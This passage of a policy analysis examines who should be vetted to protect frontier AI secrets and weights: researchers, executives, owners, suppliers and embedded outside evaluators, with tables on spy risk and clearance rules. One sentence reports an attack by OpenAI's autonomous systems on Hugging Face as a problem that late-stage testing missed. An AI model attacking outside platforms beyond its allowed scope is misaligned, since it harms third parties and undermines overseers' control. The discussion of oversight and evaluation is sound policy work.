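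The resulting list has 44 attack methods, 38 of which also appear in RAND's earlier study of model weights. Five of the six new ones are ways of seeing or hearing something, or of getting someone to talk:

- learning from former employees
- drawing information out of someone in conversation, known as elicitation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
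- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

The sixth is to tamper with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Reading over shoulders can be effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which 91 per cent of testers' attempts to capture sensitive information by looking around succeeded.

The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning spying through people, and judged that even an amateur could exploit former employees. These are the opinions of 20 people, mostly security specialists. Three had expertise in human intelligence attacks, and only one had expertise in AI research. They were well placed to judge how spies work, but less able to judge which secrets a rival would find most useful or how much research a rule would disrupt.

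Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add personnel measures at each of their five insight security levels. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Main personnel measures added |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Non-disclosure agreements that explicitly cover insights |
| ISL2 | Security training; formal exit procedures; protected ways to report concerns |
| ISL3 | Background screening for relevant jobs; spot checks; software that flags unusual behaviour |
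| ISL4 | Approval for travel; reporting of relationships that could create a conflict or a risk of coercion; monitoring of movements and communications; compulsory leave; review of publications; searches on leaving secure areas |
| ISL5 | Cleared personnel only, or an equivalent check, for specific insights; no remote work; tighter travel limits; possibly housing on site |

Screening at ISL3 can use commercial or government services but does not require a clearance. Clearances first appear at ISL5, by which point a researcher would already need permission for some foreign trips and have to tell the company about certain relationships. She might also have to live next to her laboratory. Many researchers would find these requirements harder than filling in a long clearance questionnaire.

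This order makes some sense, because a company doesn't need government clearances to make staff report their relationships, though it may struggle to find out who a new friend really is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not rank the measures within a level, so their work does not show whether a clearance would help more than the travel rules at the same level.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations were primary risks to insights. They disagreed about whether strict measures were worth the damage to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have serious drawbacks. Under the benchmark, each company decides which insights justify strict measures.

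### Aschenbrenner's argument in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for vetting two years before RAND's study appeared. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he wrote that developers needed to protect their algorithmic secrets years before they needed the same protection for their weights, because they were already inventing the methods that would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He estimated that stealing those methods would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

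Aschenbrenner said that thousands of people across the leading developers had access to the most important secrets, with "basically no background-checking". He thought that probably only dozens at each developer needed the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, although more would need the basic idea. He wanted companies to vet those dozens, separate them from other staff and monitor them intensively.

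The word "dozens" refers to one breakthrough at one company, so the whole scheme could cover far more people. If a developer had 20 important breakthroughs and 30 people needed the details of each, it would have to vet 30 people if the groups were identical and 600 if they did not overlap. Aschenbrenner gave no source for either of his figures, and he admitted that he could not properly describe what full security would require.

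He thought private companies could defend themselves against ordinary economic espionage by adopting the habits of secretive trading firms. He cited Jane Street as a firm that keeps its advantage even though an employee could reveal its methods in an hour. The example is weaker than it looks because, two months before the essay appeared, Jane Street had sued two former traders and their new employer, alleging that they had taken a very profitable trading strategy. The defendants denied it, and the parties settled in December 2024.

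Aschenbrenner believed that only government help would be enough to protect secrets against a state's full effort. He called for security clearances with regular integrity tests, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave, and research in rooms built for classified work. These proposals resemble RAND's ISL5, but he applied them to all research personnel, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require clearances only for specific insights.

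Aschenbrenner also predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and no public case clearly confirms the prediction. He pointed to Linwei Ding's theft from Google as an early sign, but as the case now stands, Ding stole chip and data-centre designs for commercial purposes. The lack of a confirmed case is not strong evidence against the prediction, since a leak through conversation might never be discovered.

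### Whom could vetting stop?

Vetting is most likely to help against a planted employee. A foreign intelligence service may train a promising student for years and help her get a job at an AI developer. She does her work well, needs no unusual access, copies no files and, while on holiday, tells the service what she has learned. Monitoring her computer would reveal nothing, but a government investigator might find that a referee was a known intelligence officer or that part of her history was invented. If the service had prepared her carefully, the investigator might find nothing wrong.

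Vetting could also identify people whom a state could bribe or coerce. A researcher with large debts may accept a bribe, and an authoritarian government may threaten a researcher's parents if they live in its country. Having parents abroad is not a sign of disloyalty, and for many of these researchers the useful response would be advice and a safe way to report threats. Vetting might still be worthwhile because it would let the company and the government offer that help before anyone made a threat.

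RAND's list of human intelligence methods also includes seduction. An investigation at hiring does little about a relationship that begins later, though reporting rules might reveal it. Vetting staff would not help if a state pressured the whole company through an investment or a grant. It would also do little about former employees, who may no longer be subject to any checks, or about elicitation, which works even on loyal people.

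How much vetting helps depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Dean (2025) estimated in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the fictional AI scenario *AI 2027*, that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer had fairly broad access to insights and could probably reproduce secrets from memory. He assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the people with access were spies or under coercion, a rate he considered roughly consistent with the wartime atomic bomb project. In the scenario, the company later cuts the group to about 200 and then to about 100.

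The next table applies Dean's rate to groups of different sizes, and then assumes for illustration that vetting halves the rate.

| People who know the secret | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance if vetting halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 92% |
| 200 | 63% | 39% |
| 30 | 14% | 7% |

If the company vetted 1,000 people, a spy would almost certainly still know the secret. Cutting the group to 30 without vetting anyone would reduce the risk far more, and vetting those 30 would then halve the remaining risk. Dean reached a similar conclusion about the middle row. He thought a group of 200 would probably still contain at least one spy or coerced person, which would make protection against a state's top-priority operation almost impossible.

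The true rate could be much higher or lower, and nobody knows how much vetting would reduce it. The table also assumes that each person is equally likely to be a spy. But an intelligence service would concentrate on the 30 people who still had access, so shrinking the group would help less than the table shows. People removed from the group would also remember what they had learned. The company could keep new secrets from them, but the old ones would remain at risk until they went out of date.

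### Leaks without a spy

A loyal, fully vetted researcher can still accidentally give away a secret at a conference dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that researchers work in a culture of open discussion and may not know which technical details their employer wants to protect. A researcher might avoid describing a successful method but mention that another approach had failed, which could save a rival months of expensive experiments. Cleared government staff have the same weakness, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency publishes advice for them on recognising elicitation. An AI developer could teach its staff the same lessons without obtaining clearances for them.

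Researchers also change employers. *Situational Awareness* reports that Aschenbrenner's friends told him ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. This is second-hand evidence, but such emails would be easy to send because the paper's list of authors is public. A researcher who accepts such an offer may simply want a better job and have no intention of spying, so vetting her when her old company hired her would have revealed no reason to reject her.

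A clearance would give the government only limited control over what she did next. Clearance holders sign a lifelong promise to protect classified information, but it does not cover a company's trade secrets unless the government has classified them. The company would have to rely on its own non-disclosure agreement and on trade-secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can order a former employee not to use a stolen method, but it cannot bar her from a new job merely because of what she knows. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements.

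A researcher who moves between two American developers may harm the first company without harming national security. But if the first company vets its researchers and the second does not, unvetted colleagues at the second can learn the first company's secrets. Vetting would therefore be less useful if a single developer adopted it than if every developer protected similar secrets in a similar way.

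Rivals can also catch up without any inside information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways a laboratory with less computing power can make better use of what it has. It can improve its own algorithms and data faster than its better-equipped rivals, reproduce their innovations, or use their models, for example by training on data those models generate. Vetting could hinder only the second, and only when the laboratory needs information from an insider. Competitors may be able to learn which idea is worth pursuing just from the release of a new kind of model.

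These routes keep leads short. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he could not see the United States getting more than two years ahead of China. In 2026 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT who studies AI policy, told Fast Company Middle East that the best closed models were only about three to six months ahead of models whose weights anyone can download. The gap between released models is only a rough guide to how long an insight stays useful, because a rival can match a model's performance without finding the same method. But if many insights stay useful for only a few months, a government should focus its investigators on people who know longer-lasting insights or who will keep learning new ones.

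### The cost of vetting too many researchers

A rule that only cleared staff may work on insights would shut out many good researchers. Few people without US citizenship can get any form of access to classified information, and RAND's ISL5 benchmark describes a single national clearance system with no routine sharing with foreign-national staff. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic was excited to have talent from around the world, and that he hoped first that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States. A broad clearance rule would make hiring such people much harder, and some of those turned away would take their skills to a rival, which might gain more from hiring them than from stealing an idea.

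The best group to vet would be the researchers who know how a whole training method fits together and those who need to combine insights from several restricted projects. Their knowledge should stay valuable for longer than knowledge of a single trick. Most other researchers could work on one part of the method with company screening and good security training. The company would have to keep reviewing who needs vetting, because a junior researcher may have the next important idea and will know it before anyone decides it is secret.

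The atomic bomb project suggests that vetting can be too strict. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi found in 1940 that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, and how Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist then got the measurement wrong, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, but Fermi's result was a short and valuable secret, and it stayed secret because he agreed to keep quiet. Both men were immigrants from countries that would soon be at war with the United States, and in August 1940 US Army intelligence advised against employing either of them on secret work.

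## Do executives, directors and owners need vetting?

A chief executive who has no access to the model weights can still order someone else to copy them. Government vetting therefore makes sense for the few leaders who can override the security staff or who hear about every restricted project. Most other directors and investors have neither that authority nor that knowledge. A company can keep its secrets from them instead of having them vetted, as US rules already allow defence contractors to do.

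### What leaders can do without touching a system

A chief executive who worked for a foreign intelligence service could put model weights within its reach by signing an exception to the company's security rules. Suppose a company forbids staff to move weights into a building that has not passed a security inspection. A new data centre is a month from passing, but a product launch is a week away, so the chief executive signs an exception. Two custodians approve the copy, as the two-person rule requires, and the log records an authorised transfer. The log entry would be the same if the chief executive had signed the exception to help the intelligence service.

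An executive can also close an internal investigation, replace the head of security, or choose a cloud provider whose engineers will run the machines that hold the weights. Sabotage through the budget is harder to recognise. An executive who delays buying the hardware that limits outgoing data can leave the company exposed for another year while appearing to save money. Honest executives make the same decisions under commercial pressure, so colleagues cannot infer disloyalty from them. Vetting would not stop honest executives from making them.

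Leaders also learn things that compartments keep from other staff. In a company with 20 restricted projects, a researcher may know about only one, while an executive who reads a one-page monthly summary of each gets 240 pages a year covering all 20. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list executives, alongside researchers, among the people who carry critical knowledge in their heads. A summary that omits how a method works may still help a rival, because knowing that the method worked and how much computing power it saved suggests what to try. The simplest remedy is for summaries to report costs and results without naming the technique.

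No chief executive or director of an AI developer is publicly known to have spied for a state. The closest case is Jan Marsalek, chief operating officer of the German payments company Wirecard, who vanished in June 2020 as the company collapsed. British prosecutors later told a London court that he had directed a group of Bulgarians who spied for Russia, and six of them went to prison in 2025. Journalists have traced his contacts with Russian intelligence to about 2014, when he was already on Wirecard's management board. Marsalek has not stood trial, and one case is not enough to estimate how often executives become agents, but it does show that someone in a senior post can become one.

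### Pressure on the company itself

An attacker may not need to recruit anyone. RAND's list of attack methods includes "organisational leverage", which means pressure on the organisation itself instead of on one of its members. For example, a state-owned fund could offer to lead a company's next funding round if the company opened a laboratory in the fund's home country and trained local engineers. The directors might accept because the company needs the money, even if all of them were loyal and had passed government vetting.

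AI developers are vulnerable to this kind of pressure because they need so much capital and equipment. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A single partner can also have several sources of leverage over the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares the same month and may still have to provide another $10 billion in financing if Anthropic requests it and meets certain conditions.

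Both partners are American companies, and nobody has accused either of misusing its position. But a foreign state with influence over a partner of this size could press for access to technology without placing a spy at the developer. Investigating the developer's executives would not reveal that influence. Better defences include using several suppliers and writing contracts that give investors no right to technical information. The US government can also review even a small foreign investment in a company with sensitive technology if the investment brings a board seat or access to non-public technical information.

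Vetting becomes relevant when the pressure involves a leader's own finances. If the state-owned fund had also lent the chief executive money to buy a house, a clearance investigation might uncover the loan. The other directors might not know about it, and would want to before voting on the fund's offer.

### The rule for defence contractors

The United States already has a rule for which leaders of a private company it must vet, but the rule covers only companies that handle classified information. Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations requires certain senior people, whom it calls "key management personnel", to either hold a clearance or be formally excluded from classified information.

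Three officials cannot choose exclusion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires each to be a US citizen, barring exceptional circumstances, and to be eligible for access at the same level as the company. One person may hold more than one of the posts.

The senior management official has ultimate authority over the site and is usually the chief executive or majority owner, according to *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, by the law firm Blank Rome. This official appoints the other two, must stay fully informed about the company's classified operations, and must make decisions based on classified threat reports. The official also certifies to the government every year that the company has inspected its own security and corrected the problems it found. The official cannot delegate accountability to a subordinate. Blank Rome warned that the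 government had begun to signal that it would hold these officials to their new duties.

The facility security officer directs the daily work of protecting classified information. The insider threat programme senior official runs the programme that gathers and reports signs that an employee may be a danger. If different people hold these roles, the security officer must still be an integral part of the insider threat programme.

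The company must then list everyone else who holds a majority of its shares or has direct or indirect authority to influence its management. For each of these people, the responsible government agency can require a clearance or allow an exclusion. To exclude someone, the company's governing board passes a resolution and sends the agency a copy. The board must affirm that the person does not need classified information, will not have it, and "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's classified work. A director with a Secret clearance can also be excluded from Top Secret material only.

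A part-time director with no role in the classified work can meet both conditions fairly easily. A chief executive can promise not to read classified documents, but could hardly claim no influence over how the company performs its contracts.

### The rule applied to a company like Anthropic

Anthropic is a hard case for vetting owners because control of the company is not proportional to financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two bodies with power over it. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake, but they generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company formed by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

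Quartz (2026) reports that the trust had four members after Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, joined in July. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, a drug-company executive, joined as a director. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. On this reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

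The company in the table has this structure, plus an invented foreign director, and is assumed to be subject to the contractor rule. The last column is a judgement about how the rule would probably apply. No agency has published a decision on a structure like this one.

| Person or body | Source of power | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and chief executive | Runs the company; is one of the seven founders who control 50.1% of general votes | Must hold a clearance as senior management official |
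| President, who also chairs the board | Runs the company with the chief executive; is another of the seven | Probably must hold a clearance |
| Five other founders | A share in the same votes | Clearance or exclusion, depending on their jobs |
| Four trustees | Elect and remove most directors | Exclusion, if the agency agrees |
| Directors elected by the trust | A majority of the board | Clearances for some, exclusion for the rest |
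| Strategic business partners | Mostly non-voting shares, but also contracts and loans | Probably off the list; exclusion if the agency sees influence |
| Foreign director | One vote on the board | Exclusion |

The need for vetting is least clear for the trustees. They do not run the company, and the exclusion form can name a whole organisation, so the board could try to exclude the trust in one resolution. But the trustees can replace most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive, so the trustees appear to have indirect authority over management. If the agency required them to hold clearances, it would gain influence over who sits on a body meant to be independent. It would have some influence even if it accepted the exclusion, because any new chief executive the trust's directors chose would need a clearance.

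Most strategic partners stay off the list because their shares are non-voting, although their supply contracts and loans may give them more influence than a few votes would. The contractor rule is poorly suited to this problem because it focuses on officials and owners, and might not cover a supplier that could delay the company's next training run by a year.

The foreign director almost certainly could not get a clearance, so the company could only exclude her. Export controls can restrict her further. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June, a foreign director of the company would have needed a licence to use either one. If she represented a foreign shareholder, separate rules on foreign ownership would apply, and the company might have to give cleared American directors control over security matters.

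### What would an excluded director miss?

Excluding a director from secret information usually does a defence contractor little harm, because the director misses only a few briefings about one contract and can still supervise the rest of the business. An AI developer's secrets are harder to separate from the business because its unreleased models are the business. A director who could learn nothing about them could not judge whether to release one or how much to spend on protecting it.

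It would help to separate information about what a model can do from information about how the company made it. A director who has to vote on a release needs to know whether the model can find serious flaws in other people's software and whether its safeguards worked in tests. She does not need the weights or the training method. If the company withheld only those, she could still do most of her job and would have little that could help a foreign intelligence service build a model. Test results are still sensitive, and an attacker could learn from some of them which safeguards fail, but leaking them would do less lasting damage than leaking the weights or the training method.

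The resolution alone does not prevent the director from reading documents, so the company also has to close her accounts on research systems, send her separate board papers, and ask her to leave the room when the board discusses methods. The exclusion also has to bind the people who might brief her, because a chief scientist could otherwise tell her informally what the company has withheld.

### AI company leaders with clearances

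Elon Musk is the best-documented case of an AI company leader with a clearance. He runs SpaceX, which became an AI developer when it merged with his company xAI in February 2026. The Daily Beast reported that Musk obtained a Top Secret clearance in 2022, but that SpaceX's Starshield programme generally requires more than that. Starshield provides spy-satellite hardware and services to intelligence agencies.

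SpaceX's lawyers studied what might happen if Musk sought wider access, according to Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret work*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. They did this after the Journal reported in June 2023 on his use of ketamine, which he has said a doctor prescribed. One of the Journal's sources said the lawyers concluded that applying would raise the risk that Musk would be refused, and even that he would lose his existing clearance. The company might also have had to put stronger barriers between Musk and its classified work, or obtain a waiver.

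These accounts describe a company weighing an application, not a government refusal. They date from December 2024, before Musk spent months advising President Trump, so his access may have changed. Still, a large contractor operated for years with a chief executive who had no access to some of its programmes.

The government may also judge a company's product separately from its leader. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about his department's reported decision to let xAI into classified systems despite concerns at the NSA and another agency. She opened the letter with complaints about dangerous and offensive answers from xAI's model, Grok.

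A few other leaders have passed government vetting for reasons unrelated to their company roles. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he retired as director of the NSA, a job that requires the highest clearances. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned several technology executives as reserve officers, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Army officers must normally be eligible for a Secret clearance. These cases don't show what a government would decide about a chief executive whose only connection to the government was an AI model.

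### The case for clearing the chief executive

The main reason to clear chief executives is that technical controls do little to stop them from misusing the post. Better governance would also help prevent misuse. The head of security could report to a board committee, and the chief executive could be required to get its consent before dismissing her. Staff could be given a way to report suspicious orders outside the company, as contractors' employees do through government hotlines. But directors who like and trust a founder may approve what the founder asks for, and they cannot check intelligence files as the government can.

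A clearance would also let the government give the chief executive specific warnings. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that a foreign service has recruited someone on the team that manages encryption keys. If it tells an uncleared company, it has to leave out anything that might expose the informant, so the company may get only a vague reminder to watch for insiders. A cleared head of security could hear the details. But she might need to stop a training run that costs millions of dollars a day, and she could not explain why to an uncleared chief executive. The person with the power to act needs to hear the warning too, which is presumably why the contractor rule calls for the senior management official to use classified threat reports.

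This second argument supports only a few clearances, because the company needs just one or two leaders who can receive a warning and act on it. Clearing a dozen directors would add little benefit and would increase the number of people who could disclose the warning.

### Could a refusal remove a chief executive?

Contractors already face a mild form of this danger. A company's clearance depends on all three required officials keeping their eligibility, according to *FSO Requirements for a Cleared Contractor*, a guide from a recruitment site. If the government refuses to clear the chief executive, the company can find someone else with ultimate authority, move its classified work into a separate subsidiary, or give up that work, and most large companies could survive any of these.

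A law that required clearances to run a frontier AI developer would be much harsher, because the company could not give up its models and remain the same business. If the government refused the chief executive a clearance, the board would have to replace them or break the law. But some founders hold too many votes for anyone to dismiss them. Moneywise calculated that Elon Musk would have about 79 per cent of the votes under the share structure SpaceX proposed for its stock-market listing. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that losing him could significantly disrupt its management, and said it had no insurance against his loss. Refusing an owner a clearance could therefore start a long fight with the government while the model weights were still in the owner's buildings.

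The official who decides may also have a quarrel with the company. Anthropic warned investors of "political backlash" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026). In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted online that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever" (Fortune, 2026). An executive who was refused clearance would have limited ways to challenge the decision. Contractors' employees can usually put their case to an administrative judge, but since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, courts have rarely examined whether the government was right to deny someone a clearance.

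A law could keep most of the benefit of vetting without giving the government this veto. If a chief executive failed vetting, the company would have to deny them access to the weights and training methods and exclude them from all security decisions, but they could still run everything else. A cleared deputy would make those decisions, and the chief executive could not dismiss the deputy without the board's consent. Foreign-owned defence contractors already work in a similar way, with cleared American directors in charge of matters from which the owner is excluded. The arrangement would be awkward at a company whose founder also leads the research, and the founder would still remember the older methods, but a refusal would be much less useful as a way to get rid of someone.

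The company would need a cleared deputy because its leader can change faster than the government can vet a successor. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and appointed two interim replacements before bringing him back, within five days. If the law had required vetting before they took over, neither replacement could have started in time unless the government had already cleared them.

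## Which people outside the payroll would need vetting?

Many of the people who could steal a model's weights, or help someone else do it, work for companies other than the developer. Suppose that at the invented developer whose access graph contained 36 people, a cloud provider employs six of the developer's eight cluster administrators, a contractor runs the help desk, and the data centre's owner employs the staff who control the doors. A rule that vetted only the developer's own employees would miss 16 of the 36, including 11 of the 27 who could obtain the weights without a colleague's help.

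A developer can write screening requirements into its contracts with these companies, but it cannot obtain clearances for their staff without a government sponsor. Agencies usually have a reason to sponsor someone only when the government is the customer.

The SL5 draft therefore relies on contracts. Thiergart and colleagues would assign sensitivity levels to outside staff who develop critical components, as they would to the developer's own employees. They adopt NIST's text, under which the supplier gives the customer a list of everyone authorised to work on the product, so that the customer can check their screening. The main supplier must also pass the security requirements down to its subcontractors, and the developer should look into its suppliers' suppliers and the companies that supply those.

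These promises become less reliable with each further contract. Suppose a developer rents computers from a cloud provider, which leases a building from an operator, which hires a maintenance firm, which brings in a freelance technician. If each of the four contracts has a 90 per cent chance of passing on the screening rule properly, the chance that anyone has screened the technician is only about 66 per cent.

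### Cloud and data-centre staff

A cloud provider's administrators can have nearly the same power as the developer's own cluster administrators. The provider is best placed to vet them because it employs them and knows who they are. It would first need a dedicated team for each frontier developer, since otherwise the engineer on call could be any of hundreds of people. Amazon already allows only US citizens in the United States to administer its GovCloud service. A provider could also have cleared staff escort uncleared engineers, as Microsoft has done on Pentagon systems.

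Some cloud providers are also competitors. Google, for example, supplies computing to Anthropic while developing Gemini. Government vetting looks for risks such as foreign influence and debt, so it would give no reason to reject an engineer who wanted to read a rival's model to help his American employer. Chips that stop the host computer from reading a model would protect against both him and a foreign agent.

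Data-centre technicians handle the machines. Under the SL5 draft, visiting technicians would need a constant escort at SenL-5, which becomes expensive when hardware fails often. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Many faults don't need a visit, but having a small regular crew vetted might still be cheaper than escorting every visiting technician. A developer could ask for such a crew in its lease.

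Builders usually leave before the first model arrives, but they can hide something in the structure. Soviet workers built the shell of a new US embassy in Moscow, and by 1985 the Americans had found listening devices throughout it. The United States eventually removed the top two floors and had American workers build four new ones. A large data centre may have several thousand people on site at the peak of construction, too many to investigate for one building. It makes more sense to vet those who install the locks, alarms and data cables in the secure rooms, and to inspect everyone else's work.

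### Chip and network suppliers

An engineer at a chip company could weaken the security of every chip that runs a customer's model without ever seeing the model. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who altered a chip during manufacture could install a back door that bypassed all other security mechanisms.

Some of the most sensitive jobs involve the keys that identify each chip. In the SL5 design, the manufacturer embeds a secret key in the chip, which the chip uses to prove it is genuine before another system sends it sensitive data. A factory employee who copied the keys might be able to make a hostile machine pass as genuine. The people who sign the chip's built-in software have similar power, because a customer's machines will accept whatever they sign.

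A developer has limited influence over who its suppliers employ, and a supplier with many other customers may refuse to name its engineers. The US government would also struggle to clear those engineers, because factories in Taiwan make many of the most advanced chips. A private company can use the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits chip makers, only when working on a government contract.

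The developer can test the product instead, although this has limits too. The draft calls for tests on a sample of chips before the developer accepts them. If an attacker had altered ten chips in a delivery of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. A back door in the design would be in every chip, but a test of whether the security features work might not reveal it.

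Using two suppliers works better for the network devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. The draft requires two devices in series from different manufacturers, so an attacker would have to defeat both. If each manufacturer independently has a 1 in 50 chance of employing someone who has sabotaged its device, the chance that both do is 1 in 2,500. With a single manufacturer, vetting that halved the risk would reduce it only to 1 in 100.

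### Software contractors

Contract engineers who have accounts on a developer's systems are the easiest outsiders to include, because the company can grade their jobs as it grades its own. People outside the company don't know how many of these contractors there are. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access to their internal models, from sending queries to reaching the weights, and how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters. Regulators would receive this information in confidence, since it could help a malicious insider. A government planning a vetting scheme would need the same figures.

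Other contractors influence a model without access to its weights. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach the AI industry, notes that many of the people who help to fine-tune models are poorly paid gig workers, and that little is known about their values. A hostile worker could give bad answers high ratings. Having several workers rate the same answers and comparing the results would guard against this more cheaply than vetting thousands of temporary staff.

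Contracts don't cover volunteers, who write much of the free software that companies use. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers before adding the back door. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is, so a company that used the tool could not have vetted them. It would have had to examine the code or, as the SL5 draft suggests for critical components with unacceptable risks, build its own version.

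### Evaluators inside the developers

Outside evaluators check whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer's safety measures work. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo, itself an evaluator, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

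Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive "employee-like" access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

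In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

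| Evaluator | Team or duration | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within agreed limits | Apollo can explain its conditions and limits publicly |
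| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models, including at least one internal one; raw reasoning; selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The case for vetting METR's six evaluators is similar to the case for vetting researchers, because both groups learn things a rival would want to know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, but the evaluators who saw the evidence still know what it was.

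METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy at METR might learn secrets from both. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and METR could also assign different people to each company. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach its internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

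An evaluator who only queries a model needs less vetting than one who studies how the company trains it. Transluce's staff are somewhere in between, because they see a model's raw reasoning, which could help a rival train an imitation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to require government vetting for any of these evaluators.

### Would vetting make evaluators less independent?

Whoever vets evaluators can reject them, and OpenAI already has that power over some of the people assessing it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce staff member and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could use this power to keep out a harsh critic while citing security.

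Under government vetting, the company would no longer decide which evaluators get access, but the government has interests of its own. It buys AI models and has publicly quarrelled with Anthropic, so an official might be tempted to refuse an evaluator whose findings could embarrass a department. A clearance requirement would also exclude most foreign evaluators. If the government also classified what evaluators learned, they would need its permission to publish.

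The best reply is that independence depends on who makes the vetting decision and on what grounds. Federal bank examiners undergo government background investigations, but this doesn't make them dependent on the banks, which don't choose them. Dario Amodei cited embedded bank supervisors as a precedent when he promised in September to let evaluators in. Nuclear inspections offer another model. A country may object to an individual inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency can take the matter to its governing board if the country's repeated refusals obstruct inspections.

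A scheme for AI evaluators could work in a similar way. An office outside the company would decide whom to clear, based only on security, and the evaluator could appeal a refusal or nominate someone else. Evaluators could also publish how many people they had lost to refusals, much as Transluce plans to report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined. The office would need to vet a pool of evaluators in advance, because a full investigation could easily take longer than a six-week assessment.

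Vetting might help evaluators get more access. If a developer restricts their access because it fears leaks, a team that has passed government vetting can make a better case for reading internal messages or talking freely to staff.

Evaluators' independence is already in doubt for reasons unrelated to vetting. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's access and because some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has disclosed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

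The terms have improved in one respect. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier METR review, although it made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It has no such veto over the embedded team's reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). A fair vetting process would probably threaten independence less than a company's control over access, money and redactions.

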